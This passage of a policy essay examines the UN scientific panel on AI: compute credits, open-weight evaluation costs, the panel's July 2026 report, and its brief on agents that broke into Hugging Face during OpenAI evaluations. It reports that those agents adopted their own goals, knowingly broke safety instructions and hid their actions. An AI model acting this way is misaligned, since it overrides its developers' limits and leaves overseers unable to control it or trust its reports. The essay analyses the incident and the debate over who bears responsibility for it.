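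Compute credits let people use somebody else's chips free or at a discount. Israel already offers companies such discounts on its national supercomputer, as described in the Israel Innovation Authority's *Usage Vouchers for R&D Labs*. Credits can help a start-up or laboratory within weeks, whereas a data centre takes years. But they run out, and the owner of the chips can stop offering them. Foreign suppliers can also use them to win customers who will later find it expensive to leave.

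Open-weight models save a country the cost of training a model from scratch. An Israeli hospital could adapt one to Hebrew medical records and run it on its own machines, so the records would never leave the building and the developer could not cut off access. The hospital would still need chips to run the model and its own safeguards against misuse. It would also depend on a foreign company to publish the next version.

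The panel's last group of remedies includes national and regional AI safety institutes and the temporary placement of technical experts with regulators. An institute can tell a government how well a model works and where it fails. It doesn't help a company train its own model, but it fits Rokach's stated priority better than the other remedies do. Israel launched a national AI institute in November 2026, though according to IsraelValley's *Israël dévoile une stratégie ambitieuse pour développer ses propres infrastructures d'intelligence artificielle* (2026), its purpose is to improve public services. That could include testing the AI those services use, but such testing is different from examining frontier models.

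### Inspecting models without building them

Access to computing power affects who can check whether a model is safe. The panel finds that most member states depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". These states have to trust tests by the developer or another country, which may not cover how their own people use the system. The panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A tester in California may also not think to try a scam that involves mobile payments in an East African language. For the same reasons, a tester in Israel would want to check medication advice in Hebrew and Arabic.

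Inspecting a model requires far less compute than training one. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. The smallest allocation an academic can request on the Israeli supercomputer is eight B200 chips with about 180 gigabytes of memory each, which is more than enough to hold the model.

Suppose a research group uses those eight chips to test the model on 30,000 medication cases, the number needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 if the model makes no mistakes. Each case takes 2,000 tokens, and the model performs about two calculations per parameter for each token, so the test needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. Even at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, the chips would finish in about 42 hours.

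The human work takes much longer. If a doctor spends five minutes deciding the right answer to each case, the set takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Testing agents would take more compute and more people to read the results. Rokach presents education as a way to keep Israel competitive, but it may help his safety priority more, because skilled evaluators are scarcer than the few chips they need.

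Britain's experience supports this view. The panel groups Britain under "rest of the world" in its figures, yet Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many of the leading American models and found serious weaknesses in them. It could do so largely because it hired skilled staff and companies gave it access to their models, sometimes before release.

Access to closed models is harder for a small country to get than eight chips. The panel says that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. It describes a promising method that looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal calculations, but outsiders can use it on closed models only if the companies give them access. Israeli researchers can download an open-weight model and examine it however they like. However many Nvidia chips they had, they would need permission from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to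 do the same with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the three products Rokach named.

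## The panel's July 2026 report and its power to raise red flags

The UN panel, like Israel's researchers, cannot inspect a closed model without the developer's permission, and it cannot make a company hand over records. But Rokach told JNS that the panel would watch AI as it develops and raise red flags in time. By December 2026 the panel had clearly raised one, about ten weeks after the event that prompted it.

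### A report written in about six weeks

At the United Nations launch briefing on 1 July, co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel had written the preliminary report in about a month and a half.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists seven domains of findings:

- the science of AI and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
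- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

AI safety has no domain of its own. Loss of control shares one with electronic waste, while human oversight comes mainly under governance.

According to its disclaimer, the United Nations report represents "a broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". At the launch, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on", which, taken literally, contradicts the disclaimer. Under the disclaimer, a member may disagree with any given sentence, so nobody can quote the report as Rokach's own view.

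The looser rule is also better for raising red flags. Suppose each of the 40 members, judging independently, has a 90% chance of accepting a warning that rests on incomplete evidence. All 40 would accept it only about 1.5% of the time (0.9 to the power 40), but at least 30 would accept it more than 99% of the time. Real members persuade one another, so the true figures would be different, but a panel that insisted on unanimity would still struggle to warn of anything in doubt.

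Even without strict unanimity, agreement among so many people favours caution. Ressa said that the members did not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This caution makes the published findings more credible, but it also delays warnings about new dangers, because there is usually little evidence of them at first.

### Where Rokach's subjects appear

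The table compares the subjects Rokach raised with JNS with the text of the preliminary report.

| Subject | Where it appears | How the panel treats it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that works as designed | Sections on agents and on security | Finding: verification is an unsolved problem |
| Control systems | Executive summary and several later sections | Finding: reliable methods are lacking |
| Advice on medication | Only related passages, on health chatbots and mistranslation | No finding on drug recommendations |
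| Guardrails that people get round | A table on open and closed models, and brief remarks elsewhere | Finding: safeguards are insufficient, with no measure of how easily they fail |
| Cybercrime | Executive summary, section on agents and a long box on Mythos | Finding |
| Terrorism | Not by name; the nearest passage concerns biological and chemical misuse | Evidence gap |
| Compute | Executive summary and sections on who builds AI | Finding, with figures |

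Control and compute are the most prominent issues in the report. Ressa gave reporters three headlines from it, including that control is not guaranteed and that power is concentrating.

The panel says little about the case Rokach used to explain his safety priority. The closest it comes to an example of a drug error is a mistranslation. It also does not discuss jailbreaks, the subject of his 2025 study with Michael Fire.

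On compute, the panel pays most attention to the global South, whereas Rokach was speaking for Israel, a small, rich country with strong researchers. One criticism of the report fits Israel well. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can build domestic data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The article overstates the panel's position when it treats a global AI fund as the panel's proposed response to this problem, since the panel says only that such a fund may help.

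The panel separately lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including biological and chemical misuse but not control or verification. The panel is therefore confident that nobody has solved the control problem but unsure how much AI helps someone who wants to cause a pandemic. Rokach's op-ed presented both as about equally alarming.

### No sign of who wrote what

The report names the panel's 40 members but attributes no passage or proposal to any of them, so the overlap doesn't show that Rokach influenced it. Much of the safety material would probably have been included without him, because the panel takes several of its main points from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair. One of these points is the "evidence dilemma", the risk that evidence reaches governments too late.

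A few contributions are easier to trace. The report's explanation of why fluent text is often false adapts a figure from an article that panel member Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote. Ressa told reporters that Leslie Teo, an economist from Singapore, had gone through many of the economic questions with his colleagues. Rokach may have contributed as much or more, but there is no public record of it.

### How close the panel comes to giving advice

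Although the panel may not prescribe policy, some of its wording comes close. The panel calls AI agents a change that "demands action" and says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also describes a UN-based platform for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers as "one promising option", a suggestion that favours the UN, which created the panel.

The co-chairs were stricter at the launch about what the panel could say. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that making recommendations was not its role. So Rokach could probably persuade his colleagues to write that a kind of safeguard is missing, but not that a particular regulator should require it.

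Bengio, though, did raise an alarm, speaking for himself. He told the same reporters that AI might soon speed up its own development by doing more of the research, and that it was his role to warn that "this could happen and we're not ready". A co-chair can give such a warning as soon as it becomes relevant, but it then has only the authority of one scientist, even if a very prominent one.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

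In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects for its thematic briefs. It also mentioned AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The list, which the panel said was incomplete, did not include control or compute.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the agents that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the accompanying press release, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now occurred together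 in a real system.

The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Better-secured test environments would go a long way towards solving the problem if poor cybersecurity were the only cause, but if training can also produce such agents, they may look for gaps in those environments too.

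In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is. It also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, offers decision-makers options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity instead of recommendations.

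This was certainly a red flag, and it reached governments. The panel timed it for the week world leaders gather at the General Assembly, and Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) carried the warning the same day. Two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The warning also fell squarely within Rokach's field, but the press release quotes another panel member, Qinghua Lu, on safeguards.

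The brief's timeliness is more doubtful. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, 72 days before the brief appeared. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, so its contribution was to interpret an incident that others had already made public. According to the panel's summary, the agents' misconduct in OpenAI's training and evaluations had begun in May, so some of it was under way when the panel published its preliminary report.

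Ten weeks is too long for real-time monitoring, though it is quick for 40 people who have to agree on a text, and a hurried brief might have got the facts wrong. To monitor in real time, the panel would need a steady supply of incident reports, which it has no power to demand. The panel noted in the brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

### Whether the panel blamed the wrong thing

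In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief directs attention to the wrong cause by treating corporate failure as a technical mystery. They say the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object to language that makes the model sound like the culprit, and would start instead from legal liability.

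Some of that language deserves the criticism. The panel warns that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it also writes that agents "willingly" risked their reward for the benefit of the group, which goes beyond describing what they did. Investigators should be careful about reading a motive into text that a model produced.

But the claim that the system "didn't fail at all" depends on the ambiguity in Rokach's phrase about AI operating according to its design. The agents may have behaved as their training had shaped them to, but hardly as OpenAI wanted. Liability and misalignment are also compatible explanations, because OpenAI chose the training. Even if a court held OpenAI responsible, the company's engineers would still have to find out whether to repair the test environment, the training or both.

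Tucker and colleagues have a stronger argument about the remedy. The panel mentions civil liability but dwells on the difficulties of proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company to pay. These are real problems, though courts have dealt with versions of them in other industries.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the American inquiries into the incident. By early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a number of state attorneys general were investigating it. Unlike the panel, several of these bodies can demand documents, and California's attorney general has served a subpoena. They are better placed than the panel to establish what OpenAI knew and when, though their first duty is to Americans.

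### A brief that touches on compute

By 20 November the panel had also published a brief on AI capacity-building, meaning the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to benefit from AI. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by UNIN, a network for UN staff, gives shared computing as one practical example.

The panel mainly argues there that a country can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. Compute matters, but so do expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems. This supports the remedy in Rokach's op-ed, investment in education, more than it supports his focus on competing with the superpowers. The panel also values tests developed with native speakers, which Israel could build without waiting for more chips.

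### Speed against scrutiny

Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations foresaw some of these difficulties on 10 June, three weeks before the preliminary report came out. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knew the arguments firsthand but had also taken a side in them. He argues that a scientific panel must listen to governments to have political legitimacy, but must also be free to contradict them to have scientific credibility.

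At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. An assessment takes six to seven years, and political disputes have made approval harder. The equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three years.

Oweke notes that the AI panel's thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The first brief supports his point, since it appeared as an "advance unedited version". The briefs are therefore the panel's best way to raise a red flag quickly, but also the most likely to contain mistakes. The panel has reduced this risk by promising to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available.

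Oweke also criticises the resolution that created the panel for not specifying how it should set its rules of procedure. The climate and biodiversity bodies each have a plenary of member states that decides rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. Governments couldn't agree on comparable detail for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague text that leaves open, for example, how many objections would stop a brief. That could matter greatly to Rokach if he wanted to issue a warning that some colleagues thought premature.

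Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence, and points to accusations that some of these companies suppressed unfavourable research by their own staff. Any one of the four could block a finding if the panel required unanimity, though even all four could not easily do so if it required only broad consensus. Vague rules therefore make the conflict of interest more serious than it would seem from their number alone.

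The UN itself was another worry, since its agencies compete for mandates and money. According to Oweke, member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

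### The case for independence

At the July launch, an AFP reporter challenged the panel's restraint, saying that the IPCC had spent decades explaining climate science and it hadn't worked. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate.

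The Hugging Face brief is a good argument for his side. Under the IPCC's model, governments would have had to approve a summary describing a leading American company's failures, and the United States could have delayed or softened it. The panel did not need any government's approval. Its members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, which makes it harder to dismiss their shared findings as one country's propaganda.

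Independence does not guarantee neutrality. Salvaggio argues that the panel's attempt to sound neutral was political, because governments will treat its wording as a reference point. He has a point, since writing that an agent "escaped" rather than that a company failed to contain it affects whom readers hold responsible. But if governments had to approve the text, their choices of wording would replace the panel's.

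### The objections of the United States

When the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, its delegate told the General Assembly that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This misdescribes the panel, which cannot dictate anything. The objection applies more strongly to what may follow, since a shared scientific assessment is an obvious first step towards shared rules.

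The panel's practical difficulty is that many of the companies it most needs to warn about are American. Small countries may take its red flags seriously and still be unable to act on them, because the developers are outside their jurisdiction. The United States can act, as its inquiries into OpenAI show, but it does not accept that a UN panel should influence how it does so. Ressa hoped that leaving out recommendations would make the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Omitting them may help with American officials who want the evidence, but it doesn't answer an objection to the panel's existence.

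### From Geneva to New York

The same resolution created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss policy. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The preliminary report was the meeting's scientific starting point, and the panel expected more than 30 members to attend.

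Costa Rica has proposed some modest steps for governments to take before the next dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript. They include shared terminology, comparable risk categories, testing methods that work in several languages, and incident reports that countries can exchange. The incident reports would best support Rokach's idea of timely red flags. If a hospital in one country and a bank in another reported similar failures in the same format, somebody could notice the pattern before a third organisation was affected.

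The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report is due to inform it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to move faster than this schedule suggests. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The panel could supply evidence for the framework, but it could not provide the oversight without new powers to inspect systems and obtain records. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the framework. The General Assembly session that may reconsider the panel's future will also open before the one-year deadline.

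If the panel works as it did on the first report, the evidence in the next one will be at least a month old when the report is published. A serious incident in the last weeks before the New York dialogue would probably come too late for the annual report. If the panel then took as long to write a brief as it did the first time, its written warning would reach governments after the dialogue had ended.
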